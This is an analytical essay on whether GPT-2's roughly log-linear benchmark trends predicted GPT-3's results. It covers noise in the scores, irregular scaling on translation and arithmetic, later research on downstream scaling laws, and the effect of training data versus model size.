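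In nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy described a model that passed GPT-2's CORE score in January 2026. Training took about three hours on eight H100 chips and cost about $73. He estimated the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at $43,000, based on a week's use of 32 Google TPU chips. By early March, he had cut the time to about two hours and the cost to $48, mainly by changing the training text. Later that month, the time fell to 1.80 hours, thanks to changes an automated research system had found by experimenting on a 12-layer model.

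The January model had 24 layers with a width of 1,536, while GPT-2 had 48 with a width of 1,600. The smaller model matched GPT-2 because its training text, training method and design were better. The constants a and b in the log-linear formula therefore describe models built in one particular way. Using the same training text for all four WebText models was a good way to isolate the effect of size, but a line fitted to their scores can't predict an arbitrary model's score from its parameter count alone.

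### How much four training runs can show

A straight line has two adjustable constants, so four scores provide little evidence of whether it is the right shape. The largest WebText model was only 13 times the size of the smallest, and a gentle curve can look straight over such a short range. The shape could also depend on the measure, because exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct answer while F1 gives some, so the same improvement could look like a straight line on one and a curve on the other.

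The paper has no error bars, and some of the uncertainty in its scores comes from the limited number of test questions. LAMBADA has 5,153 passages, so each model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of ambiguous pronouns that the paper also plots by size, has only 273 items. GPT-2 scored 70.70 percent on it, with a standard error of almost 3 points, which is too large to tell a straight line from a slight curve.

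Scores can also vary between training runs, which OpenAI could have measured only by training each model more than once. Karpathy did this with a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. He reported in nanochat's *Leaderboard* that seven runs of the same training command produced CORE scores from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with an average of 0.2571. Three of the seven scored below GPT-2. He also found that changing the order of the training text could improve the results slightly.

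A spread of 0.0165 is 1.65 points on a scale of 100. Averaging over 22 tests should have smoothed out some of the noise, so scores on a single task could vary more. The WebText models had a different design and different training text, so their scores may not vary by the same amount. But variation of a point or two would be enough to obscure the shape of a curve based on four models, though not to produce LAMBADA's 17-point rise.

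Differences in tuning could also have affected how performance rose with size. OpenAI adjusted the learning rate separately for each model, but the paper gives a single batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its parameters. It was 512 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, or about half a million in total. Karpathy used the same batch size for a 12-layer model and later found that a 26-layer model did better with a million tokens. If the same was true of the WebText models, the larger ones were at a disadvantage, which would make the benefit of size look smaller than it was. The effect was probably modest, since the larger batch shortened Karpathy's training time by only about 5 percent, even with a small cut in the amount of training text.

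Training time may matter more. All four models were still improving when OpenAI stopped training them, and if the larger ones had more left to gain, longer training would have made the curves straighter. The published results aren't enough to distinguish this from a real decline in the benefit of size.

Karpathy designed nanochat to make such comparisons cleaner. The user chooses the number of layers, and the software sets the width, learning rate, length of training and other settings by fixed rules. Kostov (2026) relayed in *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* that Karpathy trained a whole series of models this way to give developers confidence in their extrapolation before they pay for "the big run".

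## The argument from GPT-2 to GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than 110 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI published two versions of the paper describing GPT-3, and they differ greatly in how much the case for building it relies on GPT-2's log-linear scores.

### How OpenAI cited the result

In the version for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-2 had at best matched some trained systems on a single dataset, and that on most tasks it fell far short of even simple trained systems. But they saw "a potential way forward" in the "relatively consistent log-linear trends" in its performance as model size increased about tenfold. They trained GPT-3 to test whether the gains would continue over a further hundredfold increase.

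The introduction to the longer version, first posted in May 2020, doesn't mention these trends. Brown and colleagues instead cited GPT-2 there for its low scores, 4 percent on Natural Questions and an F1 on CoQA more than 35 points behind the best system. They were optimistic because language models had grown from 100 million to 17 billion parameters in a few years, improving at each step, and because there was new evidence about loss.

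That evidence came from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a January 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, all of whom also worked on GPT-3. They found that with enough training data, loss falls smoothly as a power law in model size. Brown and colleagues added that loss tends to track scores on many tasks, so they considered it "plausible" that the ability to pick up tasks from a prompt would also grow with model size.

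Kaplan's group made far more thorough measurements than the GPT-2 team, but they measured loss, not task scores. The GPT-2 team measured task performance, but in only four models. This is probably why the NeurIPS version of the GPT-3 paper cites both.

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers and now heads the AI company Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that the bet on scaling was "a 50/50 thing" when he first saw the scaling in 2019. He thought those were much better odds than anyone else would have given (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). He had formed the hypothesis earlier, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which covered AI in general, including robotics and game-playing systems. He dated the document to 2017 but also said that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it 2018.

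GPT-2 seems to have strengthened a belief in scaling that Amodei already held. He recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices around that time and seeing it continue the pattern, a rough form of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. His account is one person's memory after seven years, and his company depends on scaling, so it is weak evidence about why OpenAI as a whole went ahead.

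Some later accounts understate GPT-2's abilities. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's survey of the field, describes GPT-3's ability to perform tasks from few or no examples as "mostly absent in the much smaller GPT-2". That is fair for summarization and question answering, but hard to reconcile with GPT-2's F1 of 55 on CoQA, a reading comprehension benchmark. It also makes GPT-3's ability seem to have appeared suddenly, whereas the NeurIPS version presents it as the continuation of a trend.

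The case for a much larger model rested on three assumptions: that scores would keep rising in models larger than GPT-2, that they would rise steadily enough to predict, and that the increase in size caused the rise.

### Whether scores kept rising

OpenAI trained eight models for the GPT-3 paper, and Brown and colleagues published every task score for each. These are some of the results:

| Parameters | CoQA, zero-shot (F1) | Natural Questions, zero-shot (%) | Natural Questions, few-shot (%) | LAMBADA, zero-shot (%) |
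|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 34.5 | 0.64 | 1.72 | 42.7 |
| 350M | 55.0 | 1.75 | 4.46 | 54.3 |
| 760M | 61.8 | 2.71 | 7.89 | 60.4 |
| 1.3B | 65.3 | 4.40 | 9.72 | 63.6 |
| 2.7B | 71.1 | 6.01 | 13.2 | 67.1 |
| 6.7B | 72.8 | 5.79 | 17.0 | 70.3 |
| 13B | 76.3 | 7.84 | 21.0 | 72.5 |
| 175B | 81.5 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 76.2 |

Scores on these tests clearly kept rising. The few-shot results on Natural Questions, which are the ones to compare with GPT-2's 4.1 percent, are also close to log-linear. A straight line from the smallest model to the largest rises 9.0 points per tenfold increase in size and passes within 1.3 points of each of the six models in between.

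Scores on the other tests rose less with each increase in model size. On CoQA, the first tenfold increase added about 31 points and the second added 11, while the final thirteenfold increase added only 5. The gains on LAMBADA over the same steps were about 21, 9 and 4 points.

Straight lines through the 2019 scores, extended to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, predict about 96 percent on LAMBADA and about 10 percent on Natural Questions. GPT-3 scored much lower on LAMBADA, at 76.2 percent, and much higher on Natural Questions, at 29.9 percent. The two models' scores are not fully comparable, because GPT-2's LAMBADA score relied on a stop-word filter and GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia, which Natural Questions draws on heavily and GPT-2's training text, WebText, left out.

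Yonatan Bisk and colleagues had already noted in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020) that doubling model size between two recent record-holders added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA. They argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues replied that the path was "still promising", since GPT-3 beat the previous record by 8 points. Both sides had a point, because each further gain took far more resources than the last, but the gains hadn't stopped. With worked examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 reached 86.4 percent, although the same format cut the smallest model's score from 42.7 to 22.0 percent.

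Scores on some tests barely changed. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4 percent with examples, no better than guessing. On ANLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller model scored close to chance even with examples. GPT-3 reached 40.2 percent on the hardest round, compared with about 33 percent for guessing.

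Brown and colleagues' full table of results includes no summarization test, so the GPT-3 paper does not show whether the 2019 trend on that task continued.

### Whether the rise was predictable

Loss behaved as OpenAI had hoped. It followed the 2020 power law over two more orders of magnitude of training compute, the amount of calculation spent on training, with only small deviations. Task scores were less orderly, as translation and arithmetic illustrate:

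| Parameters | Romanian to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | Romanian to English, one-shot (BLEU) | Two-digit addition, zero-shot (%) | Two-digit addition, few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 350M | 2.7 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 760M | 3.1 | 23.0 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| 1.3B | 3.2 | 26.3 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 2.7B | 16.3 | 30.6 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| 6.7B | 8.3 | 33.2 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| 13B | 20.2 | 35.6 | 15.4 | 55.5 |
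| 175B | 19.9 | 38.6 | 76.9 | 100.0 |

Brown and colleagues wrote that translation improved smoothly with model size in all three settings, but their zero-shot scores did not rise smoothly. The Romanian score jumped at 2.7 billion parameters and then halved at 6.7 billion. Scores for four of the other five language directions also dropped at that step.

A single worked example raised the 6.7-billion-parameter model's translation score from 8.3 to 33.2. The model could evidently translate, but often didn't when given only the instruction. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both a model's skill and whether the prompt brings that skill out, and a prompt's success at this can change erratically from one model to the next.

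Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* that models may struggle with zero-shot prompts because the prompts don't resemble the text they were trained on. They instruction-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model, which then beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets. But the same tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at kinds of task that the tuning hadn't covered.

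Addition was harder to predict. A forecaster extrapolating from the models up to 2.7 billion parameters would have expected GPT-3 to get perhaps 2 percent of the sums right without examples, but it got 76.9 percent. The rise may have been less abrupt than it looks, because the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters is proportionally as large as the range of the four WebText models, with no model in between. Exact-match scoring may also have made the rise look more abrupt than it was.

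Most of the GPT-3 results looked more regular than this. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, an online analysis, plotted them by category against loss and found that most were "reasonably linear", with arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI as the main outliers. It attributes part of this regularity to selection, since all the tasks were suitably difficult for the language models of the time. Tasks that every model failed or every model passed would have shown no trend.

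Researchers still disagree about how predictable task scores are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39 percent). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse. The result for a given task could also depend on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean trend in one group's models but rose and fell in another's.

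On the other side, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy on 12 tests, LAMBADA among them, using the formula

−log(Q) = A / Cᵅ

where Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100 percent without passing it. For multiple-choice tests, they first adjusted accuracy for guessing.

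They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This is good accuracy, but the increase in compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was much larger. They left out results less than 5 points above chance because these were too noisy. On the addition test, that would have excluded every zero-shot result below 13 billion parameters, so the method couldn't have predicted the jump in accuracy.

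Even so, in 2019 their formula would have given a better prediction than a straight line. Fitted to the four WebText models' LAMBADA scores, with model size in place of compute, it predicts about 84 percent at 175 billion parameters. That is 8 points too high, while the log-linear prediction is 20 points too high.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) supports parts of both positions. It observes that some tasks improve with scale while others plateau or get worse, and concludes that no simple family of formulas covers them all. It instead proposes a neural network that learns to forecast scores from the earlier results of many models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve.

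The assumption that loss tracks task scores has held up well for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites recent research which found that such models have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or design. OpenAI trained the GPT-3 models on the same data as each other, but trained GPT-2 on different data.

### Whether size was the cause

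A NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper found the improvements "not that surprising", because GPT-3 had more training data and compute as well as more parameters. This objection is weak for comparisons within the GPT-3 series, because all eight models trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources. The differences between them therefore come mainly from size, though settings such as the learning rate also varied.

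It is a much stronger objection to any direct comparison with GPT-2. The GPT-3 series includes a model with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, which gives a rough idea of what changed apart from size:

| Test | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-3 series (1.3B) | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, zero-shot (F1) | 55 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| Natural Questions, few-shot (%) | 4.1 | 9.7 | 29.9 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 11.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 |
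| LAMBADA, zero-shot (%) | 63.2 | 63.6 | 76.2 |

On French-to-English translation, about 70 percent of the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 already appeared in the smaller GPT-3 model. The figure is about 40 percent for CoQA, 20 percent for Natural Questions and almost zero for LAMBADA. The gain in translation most likely came from the training text. OpenAI had filtered non-English text out of WebText, GPT-2's training set, whereas 7 percent of GPT-3's text was not in English. The prompts also differed, as the GPT-3 series received 64 worked examples for translation and question answering and could take in twice as many tokens as GPT-2.

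Amodei also emphasizes the training text. He told Patel that models trained on narrow collections, such as GPT-1's books, didn't generalize well to other kinds of text, and that this changed only with broad scrapes of the internet like WebText. Breadth can't explain why the larger WebText models beat the smaller ones, since all four were trained on the same text, but size might have helped less without it. His "Big Blob of Compute" list had seven items, including the quantity, quality and breadth of data and the length of training, but it didn't list the number of parameters separately.

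The amount of training text also matters, and OpenAI's plan was flawed in this respect. Citing the 2020 scaling laws, Brown and colleagues trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues revised the balance between size and data in their work on Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model. Their results imply that the best ratio for a fixed amount of compute is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, which Krajewski and colleagues used for their main experiments. GPT-3 was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and the 13-billion-parameter model on 23.

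Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute could have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI's sources contained only about 500 billion tokens, so the company would have needed to collect more text or repeat what it had.

Krajewski and colleagues also give a version of their formula that separates the two factors:

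−log(Q) = A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants for each test. If D stays fixed, making the model larger shrinks only the first term, so accuracy levels off below 100 percent. This may partly explain why CoQA and LAMBADA scores flattened in the GPT-3 series, where every model was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Total compute reflects both factors, but it doesn't reliably predict a model's abilities on its own. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that abilities such as reasoning and following instructions vary substantially even among models trained with similar compute.

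### The bet in 2026

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that pre-training on next-word prediction, the only training GPT-2 and GPT-3 received, was still bringing gains. Companies now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Amodei said that other companies had published mathematics scores that rose log-linearly with the length of this training, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. The 2019 claim had the same form, but was about model size instead of training time.

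Patel pointed out that there was "no publicly known scaling law" for reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't test this claim as thoroughly as they can test the GPT-3 results. He also raised the objection that a system that learned as people do wouldn't need billions of dollars' worth of data and computing, or special training exercises to learn to use a spreadsheet. He loosely attributed this objection to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Amodei agreed that models need far more text than people do and called this a real puzzle, but he guessed that it wouldn't matter. Amodei now gives a 90 percent chance that within ten years AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center".
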